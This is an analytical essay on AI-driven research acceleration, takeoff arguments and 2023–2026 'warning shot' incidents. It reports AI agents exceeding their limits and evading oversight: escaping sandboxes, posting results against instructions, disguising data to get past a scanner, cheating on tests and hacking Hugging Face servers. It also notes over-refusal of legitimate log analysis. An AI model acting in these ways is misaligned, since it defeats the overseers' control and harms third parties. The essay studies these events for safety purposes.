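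Other parts of research can hold back the whole in the same way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents speed up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents make half the work of AI research a hundred times faster, the research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. If they speed up 95% of the work that much, it goes about 17 times as fast. Most of the gain comes late, when few slow parts are left, so takeoff could be more abrupt than one would expect from the early gains.

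Bottlenecks also make productivity figures hard to interpret. A July note from METR (2026) gave two possible explanations for an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. Agents may have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers moving their time to other work because more code was of little use. Or coding may have become only moderately faster, but extra code was very valuable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* warned that a speedup in employees' work doesn't imply an equal speedup in AI progress, and called the public evidence on this "extremely limited".

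In a survey of 101 OpenAI staff described by The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. EconoTimes reports that the alternative was to give up 30% of the team's computing power. If the two trades are worth about the same, losing a given share of its chips hurts a team more than losing the same share of its people. This is some indirect evidence that computing power was already the scarcer of the two, although the answers were hypothetical.

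### What agents do at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

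Agent use in OpenAI's research organisation grew quickly. Before June, all its agents together ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, and The Rundown AI gives a figure of 5.7 for the November report. One team that used to help researchers fix their experiments stopped holding office hours. Running time is a poor measure of results, because an agent stuck in a loop also adds to the total.

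OpenAI also estimated how often agents finished real tasks without any help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents, not from better models. Success also varied greatly with the type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

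These rates are far below what one might expect from METR's time horizons, and Naam found the same gap between test tasks and work inside companies. The low rates are also why OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

A 46% success rate is too low for agents to run a project alone, because failures compound over a series of tasks, as they did over Auto-GPT's steps. At that rate, an agent would complete ten tasks in a row 0.04% of the time, compared with 35% at a 90% success rate.

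Agents also play little part in deciding what to study. When OpenAI sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's taxonomy of AI research tasks, high-level planning made up a minimal share. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

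In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness directly by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with computing power and web access. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote. R&D World reports that they rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and criticised weak experiments and conclusions the results didn't support. There were only two cases, and the reviewers had their own answers to compare with. But Owen, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that AI can't yet do this work.

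### How much faster progress has become

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure the effect on AI progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They compared growth since October 2025 in Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks with the index's growth over the previous year and a half.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9) on the main estimate, and 1.3 times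 as fast on the estimate that includes other developers.

Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it wrote in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. That version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The difference from 2 is small, but it matters if companies or governments treat a doubling as a threshold for action. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

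A doubled pace doesn't show that a exceeds b, because handing more research to agents raises the pace even if every later doubling of software takes longer than the last. Companies have been handing over a growing share. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimated Claude led less than 1% of its research in February and 26% in August, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. To estimate the feedback, researchers would have to hold the number of chips roughly constant and see whether progress keeps accelerating after agents have taken over most of the work.

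That point has not come. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. For now the effect looks like a strong but ordinary productivity gain, measured at one company on tasks with clear answers.

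### How AI 2027 describes the acceleration

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which such a gain could lead to a sudden takeoff. In early 2026, a fictional company called OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. In January 2027, it improves them 3 times as fast.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain has an AI by March 2027 that programs better than any person. It runs 200,000 copies, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress rises to only 4 times its normal rate, because programming was only one bottleneck. By September, a new model is better than any human at AI research as a whole. The company runs 300,000 copies that think about 50 times as fast as people, and its algorithms improve 50 times as fast as they would without AI, or about a year's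 progress every week. Superintelligence follows before the end of the year.

The scenario already includes a shortage of chips for experiments, which is why an enormous workforce of AI researchers, each working at 50 times human speed, raises the rate of progress only 50-fold. It still predicts a sudden takeoff because it assumes that a 50-fold speedup is possible despite the shortage.

METR's estimate for October 2026 falls between the scenario's factors for early 2026 and January 2027. The two measure slightly different things, since METR's estimate is based on benchmark scores and the scenario's factors are based on improvements in algorithms. Their agreement is also weak evidence about the later stages. Going from a factor of 1.5 to 3 requires good research assistants, but going from 4 to 50 within six months requires agents that choose research directions better than the best people.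 That is the ability agents most clearly lack in OpenAI's interviews and in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

### Whether safety research can keep pace

Agents could also speed up alignment work. If safety research accelerated as much as the rest of AI research, the same amount of it could be done in a shorter takeoff. OpenAI wrote in its September post that it "cannot assume" safety research will speed up that much.

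*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. After another AI checked the code for cheating, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored it.

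The scaffold is a modern version of the 2023 designs. Agents began every attempt in a fresh session and used a memory file to see what they had already tried. They also shared a forum and a leaderboard, so they could build on one another's code.

Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

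A model that went from 0.4 to 0.9 would have closed 0.5/0.6, or 83%, of its gap to 1.0. The score for each problem is the geometric mean of the results on its benchmarks, which lowers the score of methods that neglect one of them. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%.

The best methods improved all ten behaviours without significantly lowering scores on three tests of general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, with up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

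On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. That comparison overstates the agents' advantage. The human figure is an average over the proposals, and Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents have a clearer advantage in cost, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

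In a further test, a weaker model tried to align a stronger one, which is closer to what a fast takeoff would require. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now produce much of a model's ability.

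All of this depends on a good measure. The agents could try 150 methods because a program measured which ones worked. Nobody has such a program for the failures people worry about most in a takeoff, such as a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. An agent could raise every score without fixing that problem. Agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The monitor found these attempts partly because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but that safeguard is weakening in newer models.

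Agents can probably help safety research keep pace where people can define success in advance. Capability research has the same advantage on a larger scale, because benchmarks and tests cover so much of it. If agents speed up measurable work the most, problems that need human judgment, including much of alignment, could fall further behind as takeoff accelerates. More people working on these problems can partly offset this. EconoTimes reports that the work OpenAI's staff put into safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked.

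### Byrnes and sudden takeoff from a different kind of AI

Everything so far assumes that language models, or systems developed from them, will be the AI that takes off. Steven Byrnes disputes this in *Foom & Doom* (2025), two forum posts whose title uses "foom" as slang for a very sudden takeoff. He expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, for the same reasons he doubts they can learn as people do. He thinks the dangerous system will work more like a brain, learning continually from its own experience and choosing actions for their expected results.

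Byrnes argues that the brain shows such a system is possible and may be fairly simple. The human cortex learns language, mathematics and rocket engineering, though evolution never selected people for the last two. Byrnes infers that the cortex uses a general learning method that researchers could one day discover and write as a program.

Such a method would give little warning. Language models are useful early because they copy what people have already worked out, but an AI that has to work things out for itself would look like one more unimpressive research project until its learning method was nearly right. Byrnes thinks that once the method could match a person's understanding, little would stop it from going much further. He guesses that 30 person-years of research or less might separate a system that seems irrelevant from a superintelligence, which a team of 100 could complete in under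 four months. The system might also run on modest hardware, and its takeoff would not depend on AI agents speeding up the research.

If Byrnes is right, people can learn little about the takeoff that matters from the gradual improvement of language model agents or from the failures they see in them. Ruthenis reached a similar conclusion in 2023, but mainly from what language models seemed unable to do. Byrnes adds a reason why the alternative to language models would arrive suddenly.

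Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the posts, expected a slower takeoff even from a new kind of AI. New methods in machine learning have usually started out inefficient and improved through many separate discoveries. A working copy of the brain's learning method would probably need the same kind of tuning, and its weak early versions would attract money and attention. This is a version of Christiano's argument that a slightly worse technology comes first. Byrnes answers that usefulness rises steadily for systems that imitate people but need not for a system that learns everything itself.

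Another reply is that language model agents may become very capable before brain-like AI appears, which Herd thought more likely than not. Companies and governments would already have powerful AI systems for research, security and monitoring when brain-like AI arrived. The progress of agents since 2025 makes this order more plausible than it was when Byrnes wrote, since they now do a growing share of the work in leading laboratories.

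That progress also brings a risk of a sudden jump after a gradual period. Agents that can carry out thousands of experiments might discover the brain-like method sooner than people would, and developers could then run it on a large overhang of chips in data centres built for language models. The agents' poor research judgment makes this unlikely in the near term, but OpenAI has to improve that judgment to reach its target for 2028.

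Byrnes's view is hard to test in advance, because it predicts almost no visible progress until shortly before the system works. Steady improvement in language models doesn't count against it, but agents that could master and extend a new science from their notes would, because Byrnes has said that models with fixed weights cannot do this.

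## Warning shots from 2023 to 2026 and the response to them

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to arrive with almost no warning. The 2023 argument was that language model agents, by contrast, would give warning by failing early and in public. By the end of 2026, they had failed this way several times.

A failure helps as a warning only if it happens before a catastrophe, someone notices it, people understand it as a sign of greater danger, and they change what they do. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met given the earlier ones, a failure would meet all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

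### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, soon after the release of Auto-GPT, someone ran a copy of it called ChaosGPT with instructions to destroy humanity and posted the results online. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found information about a Soviet hydrogen bomb and wrote about it on Twitter, but got no further.

ChaosGPT did no damage and attracted plenty of attention, so it passed the first two tests. It did badly on the third. The agent was doing what its user had asked and was far too weak to succeed, so it was easy to treat as a joke. It showed that someone would almost immediately give a new tool the worst goal they could think of, but it provided little evidence about what a capable agent might do in pursuit of a harmless goal, which worries alignment researchers more. Developers went on building agents much as before.

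### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model did things that the usual tests had not revealed.

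One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and then published the result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cite it.

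In another case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was sending. Its reasoning and its comments to the user both openly described the disguise.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

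This failure did little harm, and OpenAI noticed it because few people had access and the company was watching. OpenAI sensibly concluded that a more persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, but it applied the new safeguards only to part of its work. It published its account on 20 July, the same day its staff found evidence that other agents, in a test without those safeguards, had broken into another company's systems.

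### The Hugging Face breach

The other company was Hugging Face, whose site supplied HuggingGPT with its tools. OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measures how well an AI can attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes without open internet access and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

The agents got onto the internet anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, though nobody had told them to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack.

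OpenAI's technical report on the breach shows that the trouble had started two months earlier:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on a shared internal server, which they began to use as a message board | Nothing yet |
| Late May | Agents used the server to reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but training continued |
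| 27 June | Agents probed the internal network, and a security tool raised an alert | Staff traced the activity to the test and the message board, and decided not to stop the test |
| 4 to 5 July | Heavy activity crashed the server, which agents had taken over | Staff took the server offline, closed some of the gaps and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents created a new message board and got back onto the internet | Nothing until 19 July |

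More than six weeks passed between the first sighting and the breach. The people who responded in July fixed a broken server, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders in charge of that response didn't realise that agents were communicating through it, or why this mattered. The early signs therefore failed the third test, even though OpenAI was the company best placed to interpret them.

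Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. The company first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack records, but they refused much of the work because the records contained attack commands. It then switched to a Chinese open model, which it could run on its own computers. On 16 July it announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer wanting to know whether its data was safe. On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity on their systems, where agents had taken control of a research cluster. The staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them during its own investigation, which is how OpenAI learned it was responsible, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental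 attack*. OpenAI said publicly that it was responsible on 21 July.

### Why the agents did it

The 898 problems included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the problems that came up on the message board during the breach, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a problem that some model had solved (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more risks some of them took.

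Most had already found the answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had solved the problem. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

Training had probably made this more likely. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts during one training run and sometimes earned rewards for it. This reward problem, which language agents were supposed to avoid, came back once developers trained them on whole tasks.

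The agents also influenced one another. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised and paused, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had expected common sense to keep a language agent from misreading its goal, but some of these agents understood that their actions were outside the task and still went ahead.

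### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Alerts about dangerous behaviour go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also says it is writing clearer rules about who can decide to stop a run, the decision that went wrong on 27 June. Other changes include stronger sandboxes and training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task instead of forcing their way through it.

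OpenAI stopped all use of the research model by 25 July and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The pause delayed the release of Astra until September.

OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot", and it is the clearest one so far. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a forum post, argues that a convincing warning shot would show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment. The breach clearly showed the ability. The misalignment is easier to dispute, because the agents were trying to complete a hacking test that people had given them.

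Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news analysis, reports that UK AISI had caught all five leading models it tested trying to cheat on hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of cases.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the weeks when the company missed the signs.

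### How governments and companies responded

| Response | Date in 2026 | Do its authors cite the breach? | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Yes | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September | Indirectly | Not law |
| President Trump's task force | 4 October | Unclear | Announced |
| Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | October and November | Unclear | Under way at Anthropic, agreed at OpenAI |

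Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu presented it as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue", as Rozen (2026) reports in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. But Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of an intrusion, so the breach gave the bill publicity and urgency but didn't inspire it.

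It is also doubtful that the bill would have covered the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and would require companies to report only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began in a test, and OpenAI had never released the main model involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises a similar doubt about Europe's reporting rules.

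OpenAI began stopping the tests shortly after it looked into the alert of 19 July, so a missing off switch was not the main problem. This fits the 2023 prediction that a company could shut off an agent that depended on its model. However, that prediction assumed the company would recognise the danger in time.

In *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu says he wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January because the hacks are continuing. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November.

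The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the abilities that the department would make developers remove, though it doesn't name Hugging Face. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, describe the proposal as following "a string of AI-powered cyberattacks". Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that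 had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

By then, public warnings from insiders had added to the alarm over the breach. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment research put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the episode drew 142 million views on X and set off calls for regulation from both parties in Washington, where the breach had already caused alarm. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent advocate of winning the AI race against China, said guardrails were needed. The effect of the breach is hard to separate from that of the insiders' warnings.

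President Trump resisted calls for more oversight that month. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A task force doesn't need a vote in Congress, but by itself it places no duties on AI companies. Bloomberg reported on 19 November that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

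The companies' decision to give outside evaluators access may matter more for the next warning. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays. Depending on how widely the agreements let them look, someone with this kind of access might have seen the message board in late May and asked why the training was still running.

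### Do warnings change anything?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), written before ChatGPT's release, Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, used Covid as a test case. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though only a few researchers had much interest in continuing it. If governments couldn't stop that, Soares saw little hope that they would restrain AI, where the money at stake is enormous and the danger is harder to explain.

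Soares had some sympathy for the reply that advisers who take such dangers seriously will be more senior next time. But he thought anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

Several readers thought one pandemic was too little evidence of how governments would respond to AI warning shots. They noted that governments had acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had dealt with the Y2K bug before it did much harm. One reader suggested that governments are more likely to respond when the harm comes at a definite moment, officials feel personally at risk and a plan already exists. Those who disagreed replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever had.

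No federal law has followed in the four and a half months since the breach, which fits Soares's view of governments fairly well. But that is a short time, and another reader noted that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take 6 to 10 years. That timescale is not reassuring if the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

Companies reacted much faster. One of Soares's readers had suggested that a warning shot might make the leading laboratories slow down without a new law, and OpenAI did slow down for a time. Another reported a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. OpenAI has delayed its models and researchers at rival companies have endorsed a ban, so 7% now looks too low. But OpenAI's slowdown was voluntary, and the company can speed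 up again at any time.

Preparation also seems to matter. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that earlier warnings had no effect because even experts disagreed about what was happening, and that an event prompts action from people who have already worked out what it would mean. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act, for example, could respond within two days because they had already written it, though for a different kind of accident.

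### Clumsy agents and clumsy institutions

Herd has remained more hopeful than Soares. In *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter* (November 2025), Herd expected that people who had ignored abstract arguments would start to worry about more competent agents once they saw error-prone ones behave strangely and do damage.

Alarm grew in 2026, but mostly not in the way Herd predicted. According to Axios, the average office manager still used AI mainly as a search engine and for writing emails, and found it useful but unimpressive. Politicians were instead frightened by an attack by test agents that the public never used and by a warning from inside Anthropic. Herd's prediction may still come true as more people let agents handle their email and money.

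In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026), Ihor Kendiukhov questioned whether alarm would be enough. Kendiukhov objects that most AI takeover stories pit a brilliant machine against a fairly competent civilisation, and thinks a moderately capable AI might succeed because people respond so badly to dangers they can plainly see. A company might skip a safety method because it adds 2% to costs, or an official might order a laboratory to switch off its filters to stay competitive. Others might help a dangerous AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

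Kendiukhov supports this with examples of blunders. At OpenAI, a bug once reversed a reward, and while the team slept, a model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. A director of alignment at Meta connected an agent to her email and had to run to her computer to stop it deleting messages. These are anecdotes, and neither came close to disaster. The breach four months later is better evidence, because OpenAI's staff had an alert, an explanation of it and the power to stop the test, but let the test continue.

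One commenter replied that a clumsy disaster would be more likely to wreck the chip factories and laboratories than to kill everyone, so AI development would halt and people would still be alive to learn from it. Herd, also replying, hoped for "a near-miss with severe damage" that would make organisations more careful. Some of OpenAI's changes after July are the kind Herd wanted, and they followed an incident with no reported injuries. But an organisation can learn from a near miss only about the mistakes it recognises as its own.

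### Was it a sign of anything larger?

The computer scientist Cal Newport accepts that the breach was serious but rejects the usual lesson from it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and that larger language models won't produce it. He notes that millions of programmers use agents every day with few problems, whereas OpenAI removed the restrictions, added dangerous features and ran a large number of agents with poor containment. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He expects more "cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

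OpenAI's tests support part of this. When OpenAI ran the models with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions, their tendency to attack its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* likewise holds the people who removed the safeguards responsible.

But recklessness in one hacking test doesn't explain what came before it. The first incidents in May happened during training on ordinary work. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the files it needed, and another was missing a protein database. The long-running model got around its restrictions during a contest about training efficiency. A reader of Newport's essay also pointed out that other companies' models had escaped their sandboxes, so the problem wasn't limited to the odd beliefs of people at OpenAI.

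Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026) explains a swarm of agents as a way of managing prompts, in which a program splits a job into steps and gives each step to a separate loop. On 1 September, Newport added that this describes ordinary coding agents and could mislead readers about the breach, in which agents at OpenAI with separate tasks had found one another through a channel that nobody had built for them.

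Newport is right that none of this proves superintelligence is near. But a warning shot only has to show that agents will break rules they understand when a task is hard enough, and that their developers may take weeks to understand what is happening. Newport also wants outside intervention, so the remaining practical disagreement is about whether stronger sandboxes and ordinary caution would be enough for more capable models.

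### Failures that nobody sees

An older objection to the idea of warning shots is that a system capable enough to be very dangerous may also be able to hide its failures, in which case the visible ones come only from weaker systems. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times a year and people notice half of the cases. If its successor misbehaves just as often but conceals 98% of cases, known failures fall from 50 to 2 and the successor looks far safer.

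Yudkowsky made this argument in 2021, and Ruthenis made a version of it in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*. The more recent forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* describes the old expectation of no warnings as less convincing now, partly because AI abilities have turned out so uneven.

The breach supports that reply because it suggests that a model can be excellent at breaking into systems but poor at covering its tracks. The main model was among OpenAI's most capable, and its agents found security flaws that no one had reported. But they also crashed a server, interfered with one another's work and left their messages where OpenAI's staff could read them.

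Even so, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' activity several times from late May onwards and didn't grasp how serious it was until after the breach. In hindsight, OpenAI's monitors could catch the agents easily because the agents wrote down what they were doing. The long-running model did the same when it got past the scanner. Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning and have more control over what they write, so the next failure of this kind may leave less of a record.
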